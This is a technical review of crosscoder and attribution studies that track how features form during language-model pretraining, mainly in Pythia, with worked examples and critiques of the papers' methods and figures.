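Tokens on which plural number and the ending *-s* don't coincide would be more informative. If the early activations shift on *children* and *geese* as they do on *cats*, the early model represents something closer to plural number. If they shift on *bus* instead, it represents the ending. Another test would be to fit a dictionary to the early checkpoints alone. If no plural latent appears, the early part of the original curve probably depended on the encoders for later checkpoints.

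### Whether unrelated features can merge

A crosscoder could also assign one latent to two unrelated features, one early and one late, which would give the later feature a false early history. Ge and colleagues argue that the loss prevents this because the two features occur on different tokens. Whenever one activated the latent, the decoders would also add the other's vector to checkpoints where it didn't belong. They add that such mergers would make latents hard to interpret, and that their interpretability evaluation shows no sign of this.

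Suppose feature P exists only at the first 16 checkpoints and feature Q only at the last 16. They are equally common and never occur on the same token, and each adds a vector of length 1. A latent that represents only Q leaves P unreconstructed, so each P token adds a squared error of 1 at each of the first 16 checkpoints.

A merged latent has to fire on both kinds of token. At every checkpoint, only half of these tokens need its vector, so, ignoring the penalty, the best decoder norm is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on each token. For one P token and one Q token, the total error over 32 checkpoints is 32 × 0.5 = 16, the same as when the latent represents Q alone. But the merged latent's L1 penalty is twice as large. If Q lasted for 21 checkpoints and P for 11, a latent for Q alone would also have the lower error, 11 compared with 16.

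The argument is weaker for related features because their tokens overlap. In the plural example, suppose suffix words and plural nouns are equally common and 80 per cent of each group also belongs to the other. A plural latent with an early decoder norm of 0.8 would then remove 64 per cent of the early error from the suffix feature. If the dictionary has few latents to spare, using one latent for both features is efficient. The merger would also be hard to notice because the two features fire on mostly the same tokens.

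The evidence from interpretation is also limited. In the preprint's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 summarized 100 randomly chosen latents, each from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, and rated their complexity. It did not score how consistently each latent responded to one thing, and if a latent merged two features, its ten passages might all come from only one of them. The unclear exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found also show that a crosscoder's loss doesn't reliably give each latent a single meaning. Sampling passages from the full range of a latent's activations would better test whether it has one.

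### Leaving out the earliest checkpoints

The choice of checkpoints can change the whole shape of a latent's history, not only its onset. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, which cover less than 0.2 per cent of training, the share of early-decaying latents in their Pythia-1B readout dictionary fell from 24 to 0.02 per cent.

The change has two plausible causes. Some latents may remain in the second dictionary but lose the early history that made them look like they were decaying. If a latent's norm is 1.0 up to step 128 and 0.4 from step 256 onward, the full curve falls by 60 per cent, but without the first checkpoints the curve is flat and the latent looks persistent. Other latents may be missing from the second dictionary because they represented patterns in the random initial weights that had largely gone by step 256. A researcher can't separate these explanations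 using the two percentages alone, but could do so by matching latents between the dictionaries according to the tokens on which they are active.

The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues could have the same problem. The earliest checkpoint in their three-way crosscoder for Pythia is at 1 billion tokens, or about step 512, so a latent that had been fading since initialization could look stable or be missing.

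He and colleagues report that the proportions of early-decaying, persistent and late-emerging latents also vary with the dictionary's width and sparsity, although the period in which the Pythia readout changes most stays nearly the same. Anyone reporting the percentage of a model's features that decay therefore needs to specify the checkpoints and dictionary settings used.

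## What the norm curves show across Pythia's training

Ge and colleagues plotted the rescaled norm curves of 50 randomly chosen latents from their largest Pythia-160M dictionary, which has 98,304 latents, and 50 from their Pythia-6.9B dictionary, which has 32,768. Most of the curves follow one of two patterns.

### Latents present at the start and latents that form later

Some latents already have large decoder norms at step 0, when the model's weights are still random. Their norms drop suddenly near step 128, recover, and then decline slowly for the rest of training. Ge and colleagues call these latents initialization features. The others, which they call emergent features, mostly begin to grow around step 1,000. They peak at many different points after that, and some appear only late in training.

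Even an untrained network's activations carry information about the current word, so a latent that fires on one word can reconstruct part of them. Earlier studies had found such latents in SAEs fitted to random networks. Ge and colleagues inspected latents from their GPT-2 crosscoder by hand and found that those present at initialization carried information about single tokens, while some that emerged during training captured more complex patterns.

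The other layers of Pythia-160M fit this explanation. Most middle layers show the same patterns as layer 6, but in layers 0 and 1 most latents exist from initialization. These two layers are closest to the token embeddings, so a latent for a single token can remain useful throughout training. The turning point at step 1,000 therefore describes the middle layers better than the first two.

Ge and colleagues do not explain the dip near step 128. It could be an effect of rescaling the activations, like the one described earlier for GPT-2, if early training adds a large vector that nearly all tokens share. Comparing the length of the average activation vector at steps 64, 128 and 256 would test this.

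Both patterns also appear in two other Pythia-160M runs that started from different random weights. They appear again when the crosscoder is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, instead of SlimPajama. The patterns are therefore unlikely to result from one particular initialization or text sample.

### How quickly latents form and how long they last

Earlier work had suggested that a model's loss falls through a series of sudden changes, each of which adds a new mechanism. Ge and colleagues asked whether individual latents appear abruptly enough to be the units of these changes. They measured the time from each latent's onset to its peak, which varied widely, with some latents appearing abruptly and others growing gradually. Latents therefore do not all appear suddenly, though particular groups of them may still be involved in sudden changes in the loss.

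Checkpoint spacing affects which latents appear to form abruptly. Late in training, a latent that took 10,000 steps to form could go from absent to full strength between two neighbouring checkpoints. If it had started to grow at step 1,000, the same growth would have been visible at about ten checkpoints.

Most emergent latents in the Pythia-160M dictionary have a lifetime of more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints, or at least 20 of the 32. Only 21 checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, so a latent that forms at step 1,000 can have a lifetime of at most 66 per cent. If its lifetime is above 60 per cent, it is present at nearly every checkpoint after it forms. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model retains what it learns and that the crosscoder can track it.

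The last 20 checkpoints begin at step 2,000, after 1.4 per cent of training, so a latent with a lifetime of 20 checkpoints was present by then unless its norm also exceeded the threshold before it formed. A latent that forms after step 10,000 can be present at no more than 12 checkpoints, or 38 per cent of the total. Most emergent latents in this dictionary therefore form early, even if many of them peak much later. As explained earlier, however, a dictionary with limited space tends to underrepresent late features, so the model may acquire more of them than the lifetimes suggest.

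### Decoder directions before and after step 1,000

Norm curves don't show direction, so Ge and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder directions at every pair of checkpoints. For most latents, the directions before step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular to those after it. The directions then change more slowly, and at the final checkpoint they still resemble those just after step 1,000. That resemblance is unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

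The abrupt turn is harder to interpret because the published plot covers emergent latents, most of which have little strength before step 1,000. The crosscoder's gate leaves a small decoder vector at checkpoints where a latent is absent, and that vector's direction may mean very little. The right angle could therefore reflect only the feature's absence before step 1,000, which is already visible in the norms. Testing whether existing features turned would require looking at latents with substantial norms both before and after the turn.

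Even for those latents, a change of direction could come from training rotating the whole activation space rather than moving each feature separately. A rotation would change every decoder direction but preserve the angles between latents, so comparing those angles before and after step 1,000 would distinguish the two cases.

### Previous-token, induction and context-sensitive latents

Ge and colleagues searched the Pythia-6.9B dictionary for three types of latent already known from fully trained models, to see which form first. A previous-token latent responds to the token before the current one, so it might fire on any word that follows *the*. An induction latent fires when a token from earlier in the text appears again, and it helps the model predict the same continuation. In a text that has already mentioned *Maria Lopez*, it might fire on the next *Maria*. A context-sensitive latent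 fires repeatedly throughout passages of a particular kind.

The rules below use the 20 passages that activate each latent most strongly.

| Type | Rule | Latents found | When most appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | One token accounts for over 80% of those before the activating tokens, but no token accounts for 30% of the activating tokens themselves | 230 | Steps 1,000–5,000 |
| Induction | In at least 20 cases, the latent fires on the first token of a repeated pair but did not fire when the pair first appeared | 827 | Steps 10,000–100,000 |
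| Context-sensitive | The latent fires over 4,000 times in the 20 passages, but under 2 million times in 100 million tokens | 822 | Steps 10,000–100,000 |

The first rule's 30 per cent limit excludes latents that simply respond to a fixed pair of words. Together the rules classify 1,879 latents, just under 6 per cent of the dictionary.

Previous-token latents appear before induction latents in training. This order is expected because induction heads, the attention heads transformers use to continue repeated patterns, rely on other heads that carry information from each token to the next position.

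However, most induction latents appear later than the ability. He and colleagues cite work by Olsson and colleagues that places the formation of induction heads about 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training in large models, which would be between about steps 1,400 and 2,900 in Pythia. The noun-list test by Armeni and colleagues points to the same period. Latents that form after step 10,000 cannot explain how the model first learned to continue repeated patterns. They may extend the ability to particular kinds of text or replace earlier latents for the same feature.

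Such replacement is called temporal splitting, and Ge and colleagues saw it mainly among latents that fire often. Context-sensitive latents are likely candidates because the rule requires an average of more than 200 activations per passage. But splitting is more common in wide dictionaries, and the Pythia-6.9B dictionary is relatively narrow. Ge and colleagues do not report how many of the late latents have an earlier counterpart.

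### Do more complex latents appear later?

The three types suggest that simpler latents form first. Ge and colleagues tested this more broadly with the complexity ratings mentioned earlier, for which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100 randomly chosen emergent latents from 1 to 5. A latent for a single word scored 1, one for phrases, categories or sentence structures scored 3, and one that responded to varied contexts with a common theme scored 5.

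Across 100 latents, complexity had a correlation of 0.309 with the time at which a latent's decoder norm peaked (p = 0.002, 95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.12 to 0.48). This is good evidence that more complex latents tend to peak later, but peak time explains only about 9.5 per cent of the variance in complexity.

Some of the scatter probably comes from the measurements. Peak times are unreliable for latents with nearly flat curves, and the complexity scores depend on one model's reading of ten passages. Frequency could also explain part of the correlation. If simpler patterns occur more often in the training text, Pythia has more chances to learn them early, whether or not complexity itself makes a pattern harder to learn. Comparing simple and complex latents that fire equally often would help separate the effects of frequency and complexity.

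### The proposed statistical phase

Pythia's loss falls fastest before most emergent latents form. Ge and colleagues propose that during this period the model mainly learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Distinct features form later, once learning these simple statistics no longer reduces the loss much. In the published version of the paper, they call the two stages a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

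Researchers call single-token frequencies unigram statistics and token-pair frequencies bigram statistics. To measure how closely the model matches them, Ge and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predicted distribution P and the distribution Q in real text:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose a language has two tokens, A and B, and A makes up 80 per cent of the text. An untrained model that gives each token a probability of 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.22. If training moves its predictions to 75 and 25 per cent, the divergence falls to 0.007. The bigram version makes the same comparison for the tokens that follow a given token.

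Ge and colleagues estimated the unigram and bigram distributions from 10 million tokens of SlimPajama. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, the unigram and bigram divergences fell to low values early in training. Over the same period, the training loss approached the entropy of these distributions, which is the lowest loss a model could reach if it knew only unigram or bigram frequencies.

The loss is the more informative of these two results. A low divergence shows that the model has learned the frequencies, but a much better model would also have a low divergence, because good predictions match the frequencies on average. The loss suggests that the early model has learned little else, though a model with imperfect bigram knowledge and some use of longer context could have the same loss.

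*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) tests this more directly by comparing language models' predictions with the bigram distribution during training. The divergence between them fell to a minimum and then rose, as one would expect if the models passed through a bigram stage and then moved beyond it.

Unigram and bigram distributions overlap, so a model that learns only how common each token is also moves closer to the bigram distribution. In the same study's models, this effect accounted for most of the initial fall in bigram divergence. The rapid fall of both curves in Pythia therefore does not show that the model learned token pairs as early as it learned single-token frequencies.

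Statistical learning also continues after step 1,000. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) looked for a single direction that encodes token frequencies in Pythia and other models. In every Pythia model tested, the encoding was absent at initialization, formed within a few thousand steps, and remained in the released model. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) gave Pythia-12B artificial texts generated from the unigram or bigram frequencies of the Pile. By step 1,000 the model had begun to adapt to the unigram texts as it read them, but it did so for the bigram texts only after step 8,000. The two proposed phases therefore probably overlap, with statistical learning dominating at first.

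A dictionary fitted to all 32 checkpoints could also make the first phase seem to have fewer features than it did. A feature that existed only from step 128 to step 512 would appear at just three checkpoints, so giving it a latent would barely reduce the joint loss. Fitting a separate dictionary to the checkpoints up to step 1,000 would show whether the early model had such short-lived features.

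### How much of the activation space the latents use

Ge and colleagues also measured how the latents share the available dimensions. They adapted a formula from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied small networks whose true features were known. For latent i at checkpoint k, the dimensionality is

dimᵢᵏ = ‖Dᵢᵏ‖² / Σⱼ (D̂ᵢᵏ · Dⱼᵏ)²

Here D̂ᵢᵏ is the latent's decoder vector rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all latents, including i. A latent whose vector is at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Two equal-length vectors pointing in opposite directions share one dimension, so each has a dimensionality of 1/2. Three equal-length vectors spaced evenly around a circle have 2/3 each, which adds up to the two dimensions they span. A latent with a norm close to zero usually adds almost nothing.

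The sum of all the latents' dimensionalities cannot exceed the dimension of the activation space. In both Pythia models, this sum first fell and then rose around the turning point. In the Pythia-160M dictionary, it eventually reached about 70 per cent of the available dimensions, or roughly 540 of 768, which averages about 0.005 dimensions for each of the 98,304 latents. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialization features at first overlap weakly and are then compressed to make room for emergent ones.

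The fall and rise are more informative than the figure of 70 per cent. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models use almost every available dimension. The total for Pythia is lower, but it describes the dictionary, which misses part of the activations, so it does not mean that the model leaves 30 per cent of its space unused. The total is even lower for Pythia-6.9B, probably because that dictionary has far fewer latents relative to the size of the activation space.

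The total also depends on the arbitrary scale of each latent. Two decoder vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees each have a dimensionality of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. If we double one vector and halve its latent's activations, every reconstruction stays the same, but the total falls to 1.44. Multiplying each decoder vector by its latent's typical activation before repeating the calculation would remove this ambiguity and show whether the fall and rise remain.

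### Why so much changes near step 1,000

The statistical curves level off at about the same time as emergent latents begin to grow and the dimensionality total changes direction. Ge and colleagues interpret this as a transition from one kind of learning to another, but the shared timing does not establish that the model has to learn token frequencies before it can form features. Training a model whose initial predictions already match the token frequencies would test this directly. If its emergent latents appeared earlier, that would support the idea that learning the frequencies normally delays them.

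The learning-rate schedule is another possible influence. Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises during a warmup period that ends at step 1,430. Step 1,000 falls within this period, and also within the window from step 512 to about step 1,600 in which He and colleagues found that the readout changes most. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* describes versions of Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M with a warmup of 14,300 steps, ten times the usual length. Crosscoders fitted to such runs could show whether emergent latents form later when warmup is longer.

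Emergent latents in the GPT-2 run also begin to rise around step 1,000. If each step used as little text as in the GPT-2 models mentioned earlier, the model had trained on far less text than Pythia by that point. The timing might then depend more on the number of weight updates than on the amount of text. This is a guess, because it rests on only two model families, which also differ in architecture and training data. Ge and colleagues could not extend the comparison to OLMo or BLOOM because neither has early enough public checkpoints.

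The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints also limits how precisely these changes can be dated. The last checkpoint before step 1,000 is step 512, so a latent first seen at step 1,000 could have crossed the threshold at any point in the 488 steps between them, during which the model processed about a billion tokens. Latents that formed one after another over that interval would all have the same recorded onset, so the turning point may be less sudden than it looks.

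## How attribution tests whether a latent matters

A latent's decoder norm measures how far a checkpoint's activations shift when the latent fires, but later layers may not use that shift. Suppose a model adds a long vector to its activations at every word of a recipe, in a direction that no later layer uses. The latent for recipes would have a large decoder norm, even though removing it would not change any prediction. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each latent contributes to a chosen output.

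A model's predictions can depend on a small part of its activations. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) splits the activations of seven language models into components, using four standard methods such as singular value decomposition, and looks for small weighted selections of components that preserve either the activations or the predictions. In the median model, preserving the activations took 73.0 per cent of the components by weight, compared with 6.6 per cent for the predictions. The selections that preserved the predictions missed about 96 per cent of the variance in the activations but lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

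These components are not crosscoder latents, so the figures do not measure the share of a crosscoder's latents that a model uses. Bernas and colleagues also keep only one token position per text. If they altered the activations only at that position, later layers could still use the unaltered activations at earlier positions, which would make the predictions easier to preserve.

### From an activation to a score for each latent

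To score latents, Ge and colleagues write a checkpoint's activation as a sum:

xᵏ = Σᵢ fᵢ Dᵢᵏ + cᵏ + eᵏ

The first two terms, the latents' contributions and the constant cᵏ, are the crosscoder's reconstruction. The last term, eᵏ, is the reconstruction error. Because the sum includes the error, it equals the original activation exactly, so the model's output stays the same until someone changes a latent.

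Let m be any number computed from the output, such as the log probability of a particular word. Setting latent i to zero subtracts fᵢDᵢᵏ from the activation. If m changed at a constant rate, the resulting fall in m would be

m(xᵏ) − m(xᵏ − fᵢDᵢᵏ) ≈ fᵢ (Dᵢᵏ · ∇m) = fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ

The gradient ∇m gives the rate at which m changes with each entry of the activation. The right-hand side, activation times gradient, is the first-order attribution score, which is positive if the latent raises m.

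Suppose one latent adds a vector of length 3 in a direction where m rises by 0.1 per unit, so its score is 0.3. Another adds a vector of length 0.5 in a direction where m rises by 2 per unit, so its score is 1.0. The second latent matters more than three times as much, although its vector is a sixth as long.

The score depends on the product fᵢDᵢᵏ, so the arbitrary scale of raw decoder norms does not affect it. Researchers can therefore compare scores between latents as well as between checkpoints.

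### Comparing a clean input with a corrupted one

Some tasks come with a natural contrast. After "The teachers near the desk", a model should prefer *are* to *is*, and changing *teachers* to *teacher* reverses the correct answer. For such pairs, Ge and colleagues replace the latent's activation in the score with the difference between its activations on the two inputs:

[fᵢ(clean) − fᵢ(corrupted)] · ∂m/∂fᵢ

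If a plural latent has activation 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is 0.8. A latent for *desk* that fires equally on both inputs scores zero, even if the model needs it to process the sentence. The score therefore isolates latents whose activations differ between the two inputs and excludes most of those that support the model's general functioning. Ge and colleagues argue that this narrower focus also makes the linear approximation more accurate.

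### Averaging the gradient along a path

The first-order score can fail badly when m levels off. Suppose m = 4f − f² and the latent's activation is 2. Removing the latent lowers m from 4 to 0, but the gradient at f = 2 is zero, so the first-order score is zero.

Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual activation. Both studies use ten points:

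score = [fᵢ − f̃ᵢ] · (1/10) Σ_α ∂m/∂fᵢ, with α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

Here f̃ᵢ is the baseline activation, either zero or the value on the corrupted input. Each gradient is taken at αfᵢ + (1 − α)f̃ᵢ. In the example, the ten gradients fall evenly from 4 to 0.4 and average 2.2, so the score is 2 × 2.2 = 4.4, close to the true effect of 4. The remaining error arises because the ten points include the baseline but not the actual activation. Using more points would reduce it.

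Bayazit and colleagues chose integrated gradients for its theoretical guarantees and because earlier work suggested that it estimates the effects of actual removals better than other attribution methods do. It also takes less computation, because removing each of 16,384 latents in turn would take 16,384 runs of the model per batch, whereas integrated gradients scores all of them in a fixed number of passes. It does this by moving all latents along the path together, so its scores can differ from the effects of removing latents one at a time. The table shows this for two latents that both have activation 1.

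| How m depends on the latents | Fall in m when one is removed | Ten-step score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed: m = f₁f₂ | 1 | 0.45 |
| Either is enough: m = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0 | 0.55 |

The true effects are as different as they could be, but the scores are nearly the same. Integrated gradients splits the credit for a joint effect among the latents involved. It therefore gives some credit to a latent that has a substitute, which removing latents one at a time would miss, and too little to a latent that works only in combination with others.

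### The output measures

For subject–verb agreement, Bayazit and colleagues use the difference in log probability between the wrong and the correct verb:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

Suppose a model gives *have* a probability of 0.6 and *has* 0.2 after "The octopi", so m is −1.10. If removing a latent changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, m rises to −0.51. The latent's effect is +0.59, which means it had been raising the probability of the correct verb relative to the incorrect one.

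Ge and colleagues use the difference in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For a pair of words, this equals the difference in log probability, because each word's log probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every word. The two groups' agreement measures therefore differ only in sign. Ge and colleagues also use the logit difference for indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" and should continue with *Anna* instead of *Tom*.

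For induction, Ge and colleagues build sequences of random tokens in which a pattern from the middle repeats at the end, and the correct next token is always a single capital letter. They found no natural corrupted version, so they measure the log probability of the correct letter and use zero as the baseline. This measure is less specific than the difference in log probability between two letters. A latent that makes every capital letter more likely would raise the score even if it contained no information about which letter came before, while taking the difference would cancel that contribution.

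### Using the ordinary training loss

The same method could measure what a latent contributes to prediction in general. The next-token loss is L = −log p(actual next token), and the estimated rise in loss from removing latent i is

−fᵢ · ∂L/∂fᵢ

averaged over ordinary text. The calculation should include the loss at later positions too, because attention can carry a latent's contribution forward. Applied to every checkpoint, this score would estimate how much each latent lowers the loss at each stage of pretraining.

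Neither Bayazit and colleagues nor the preprint by Ge and colleagues reports this score on general text. The induction measure comes closest because it uses the log probability of the correct token, which is the loss with its sign reversed, but it covers only artificial sequences. Bernas and colleagues define the same product of contribution and loss gradient for their components. However, they fit those components separately at each checkpoint, so the fits don't show which components correspond across training.

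Bernas and colleagues record the average squared score as well as the square of the average, because positive and negative effects can cancel. If removing a component raises the loss by 0.2 on half of the texts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average squared score is 0.04. A crosscoder version would have the same cancellation problem. Rare latents need similar care, because averaging over all tokens hides their effects, as it does in ΔCE.

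### Indirect effects and RelIE

Bayazit and colleagues call the change in m when a latent is set to zero its indirect effect (IE):

IEᵢᵏ = m(latent i set to zero at checkpoint k) − m(original)

They estimate it with integrated gradients and average it over the test items. To compare checkpoints, they convert the averages into shares, called relative indirect effects, or RelIE:

RelIEᵢᵏ = |IEᵢᵏ| / Σⱼ |IEᵢʲ|

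With effects of 0.30, −0.15 and 0.45 at three checkpoints, the absolute values add up to 0.90, so the shares are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. Other sets of effects give the same shares:

| Effects at the three checkpoints | RelIE |
|---|---|
| 0.30, −0.15, 0.45 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 |
| 0.30, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 |
| 0.003, −0.0015, 0.0045 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 |

The latent in the first row works against the correct verb at the middle checkpoint, the one in the second row favors the correct verb at every checkpoint, and the one in the third row barely affects the output. RelIE shows at which checkpoint a latent's effect is largest, so a reader also needs the original effects to know whether the latent helps and by how much.

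RelIE can also favour later checkpoints simply because the model has become more confident. Suppose an early model prefers the correct verb by 1.0 in log probability, and one latent contributes 0.3 of that. The final model prefers it by 5.0, and the latent contributes 0.5. The latent's contribution has fallen from 30 to 10 per cent of the preference, but the final checkpoint accounts for 0.63 of the latent's summed effect, compared with 0.38 for the early one.

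### A cut-off that does not fit the plots

Before computing RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues set any average effect below 0.1 to zero. The effects they plot for the highest- and lowest-scoring latents run from about −0.20 to 0.05 in Pythia and from about −0.15 to 0.05 in OLMo, so the rule as written would set them all to zero. If the rule applied to absolute values, only effects of −0.1 or lower would remain.

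The published shares don't fit either reading. One Pythia latent has RelIE values of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. If the effect behind the 0.01 were at least 0.1, the effect behind the 0.52 would have to be above 3, even allowing for rounding. Probably the cut-off applied to a quantity on a different scale, or the stated value is wrong.

The uncertainty matters because a cut-off can make a shared latent look specific to one checkpoint. Effects of 0.09 and 0.11 would give shares of 0.45 and 0.55 without a cut-off, but 0 and 1 with a cut-off of 0.1. Shares of exactly 0 and 1 are common in the published tables, and a cut-off could have produced some of them.

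The largest plotted effects are negative, even though the stated definition makes an effect positive when the latent favors the correct verb. Either the most influential latents work against the correct verb on these items, or the plots reverse the sign. The sign doesn't affect RelIE, which uses absolute values.

### Checking RelIE against actual removals

Bayazit and colleagues tested RelIE by removing latents and measuring the effects. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and each of four agreement subtasks, they removed the ten latents with the largest estimated effects, one at a time. They divided each latent's measured effect at the later checkpoint by its effect at the earlier one. They then calculated the rank correlation of these ratios with RelIE and with RelDec, a checkpoint's share of a latent's decoder norms. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

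The table gives the average over the four subtasks.

| Model | Checkpoints (tokens seen) | RelDec | RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3,048B | 0.797 | 0.932 |

Bayazit and colleagues report average correlations of 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for RelDec in Pythia, and 0.952 and 0.843 in OLMo. The Pythia averages match the individual results, but the 12 correlations printed for OLMo average 0.939 for RelIE and 0.888 for RelDec. RelIE's advantage in OLMo would then be about 0.05, roughly half the 0.11 difference between the reported averages.

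RelIE still does better in 20 of the 24 individual comparisons. Three of the four exceptions come from OLMo's pair of checkpoints at 4 billion and 33 billion tokens. But each correlation is computed from very few latents. With ten, a rank correlation of 0.94 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.99, so a difference like the one between 0.941 and 0.915 means little. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence for RelIE than any single value.

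RelDec does fairly well for a measure that ignores the task, and the first-order score helps explain why. The size of a latent's effect at a checkpoint is roughly its activation times its decoder norm times the sensitivity of m to the decoder's direction. The checkpoints in these crosscoders share the activation, so RelIE and RelDec would be equal if the sensitivity were also the same. RelDec should therefore fail where the later layers have changed how they respond to a latent. Its three lowest averages fit this account. Two come from the pairs furthest apart in training, and the third from the pair that includes Pythia at 128 million tokens, when the model's agreement accuracy was still near chance.

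The test mainly shows that integrated gradients gives a good approximation of the effect of removing a single latent, for latents it ranks highly. Because the test removed only latents with high estimates, it could not find an important latent with a low estimate. Removing a random sample of latents from the whole dictionary would check for such latents.

### Removing or keeping only the top latents

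To test groups of latents, Ge and colleagues ranked all 98,304 latents in their largest Pythia-160M dictionary by average attribution score over the 32 checkpoints, using 1,000 examples per task. The tasks were induction, indirect object identification and four kinds of subject-verb agreement, ranging from simple phrases such as "The parents are" to sentences with a relative clause between the subject and verb. They removed the top latents in groups of 1 to 500 in one experiment, and removed every latent except the top ones in the other.

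For induction and agreement, a few tens of latents were enough to disrupt performance when removed or to recover it when kept, consistently across checkpoints. Even 45 latents are less than 0.05 per cent of the dictionary. Ge and colleagues conclude that they found the necessary and sufficient components for these tasks, and in the published version's abstract they describe the attribution results as causal connections between feature evolution and performance.

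Removing a group shows only that the model needs something in the group, since some members may be dispensable. The recovery result also depends on whether the reconstruction error remained when all but the top latents were removed, which the preprint doesn't specify. If it did, the experiment shows that the top latents are sufficient together with everything the dictionary failed to capture. The preprint also doesn't report a comparison with randomly chosen latents of similar strength, which would show how much damage any removal of that size causes.

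The plots don't name the quantity on the vertical axis either. For agreement, it runs from about 0.4 to 1.1 over training. An untrained model's average logit difference should be close to zero, so the plots may show accuracy or a rescaled difference. Accuracy could recover fully while the model's preference for the correct verb remained much weaker than before.

Indirect object identification gave a different result. Removing the top latents damaged performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task requires more than the latents that distinguish the two people. The ranking could miss the others because it compares clean and corrupted inputs. A latent that indicates a name should come next would fire on both inputs and score near zero, but the model can't do the task without it. The contribution also seems to be spread across more latents.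 No single latent's plotted score exceeds about 0.14 in this task, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the strongest latents in the agreement tasks, which use the same kind of measure.

Ranking latents by their average score over all checkpoints favours those that last. A latent with a score of 0.30 at three checkpoints and zero elsewhere averages 0.028, while one with a score of 0.05 at 21 checkpoints and zero elsewhere averages 0.033. The first latent could be the most important in the model at those three checkpoints and still rank below the second. A separate ranking for each checkpoint would show whether the same few tens of latents are the best choice at every checkpoint.

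### What the scores can miss

Both studies score only what the dictionary captures. If a feature adds a vector of length 2 to an activation and the latent reproduces 1.5 of it, the other 0.5 stays in the error term. Setting the latent to zero removes only three-quarters of the feature, so the feature's measured effect will usually be too small. In the three-way Pythia crosscoder of Bayazit and colleagues, reconstruction damages the final checkpoint's predictions far more than those of the early checkpoints, so this problem could lower the final checkpoint's RelIE in particular. A researcher could estimate how much is missing by scoring the error term as if it were another latent, with eᵏ · ∇m.

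Setting a latent to zero is a more natural intervention than zeroing an entry of the activation vector, because most latents are already zero on most tokens. But it may still create a combination of latents that the model never produces. For example, if we turn off a plural latent on *women* but leave the latents for *women* and for groups of people active, later layers receive contradictory information. Their response may reflect the contradiction as well as the loss of the plural latent. Replacing activations with those from a corrupted input, as Ge and colleagues do for agreement, should reduce this problem because the new values come from a real sentence.

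Removing a latent may also change nothing because another latent carries the same information. Integrated gradients gives each some credit, and removing both would reveal their joint importance. Backup in later layers is harder to detect. Once the usual signal is gone, a later attention head might work out whether the subject is singular or plural from another position in the sentence. Removing latents in the middle layer, one at a time or together, would then have little effect even if the model normally relies on them.

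A latent may also have a small effect at an early checkpoint because the model already represents the feature but its later layers or its readout cannot yet use it to make a prediction. Attribution shows when a latent begins to affect a particular output, which can be well after the latent first appears in the activations. Bayazit and colleagues caution that gradient attribution does not guarantee a causal relationship, although they cite earlier work by Marks and colleagues in which it correlated strongly with exact interventions.

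## Which latents matter at which stage in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Ge and colleagues used sentences like "The teachers near the desk are" to find out which latents in their largest Pythia-160M dictionary contribute to subject-verb agreement, and when in training they do so. The verb agrees with *teachers*, although the singular noun *desk* is closer to it. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020), which introduced the CLAMS agreement benchmark, calls a noun like *desk* an attractor and notes that it makes the correct verb form harder to choose. A model has to recognize that *near the desk* describes the subject and retain the subject's number (singular or plural) until the verb.

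### Agreement across a phrase in Pythia-160M

The table lists the main contributors in the order in which they appeared during training.

| Latent | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 18341 | Plural nouns |
| 47045 | Plural nouns, especially as subjects |
| 68813 | Compound subjects, and phrases that follow a noun and describe it |
| 50159 | The ends of such phrases |
| 69636 | The ends of such phrases, more accurately than 50159 |

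The plural-noun latents could already help the model complete "The parents are", where the verb directly follows the subject. The phrase latents came later, which makes sense if the model learns to detect plurals before it learns to carry that information past other words.

The descriptions of latents 50159 and 69636 are probably incomplete. A latent that only marked the end of *near the desk* would score zero, because it would fire equally whether the subject was *teachers* or *teacher*. These two score highly, so their activations must depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. They may carry that information to the position where the model predicts the verb.

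Latents 68813, 50159 and 69636 are each the largest contributor at different points in training. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing components of its mechanism. But 50159 and 69636 have almost the same description, so they may be a case of temporal splitting, which is more common in wide dictionaries like this one. If a single phrase-end latent covered both periods in the 6,144-latent dictionary, splitting would be the better explanation.

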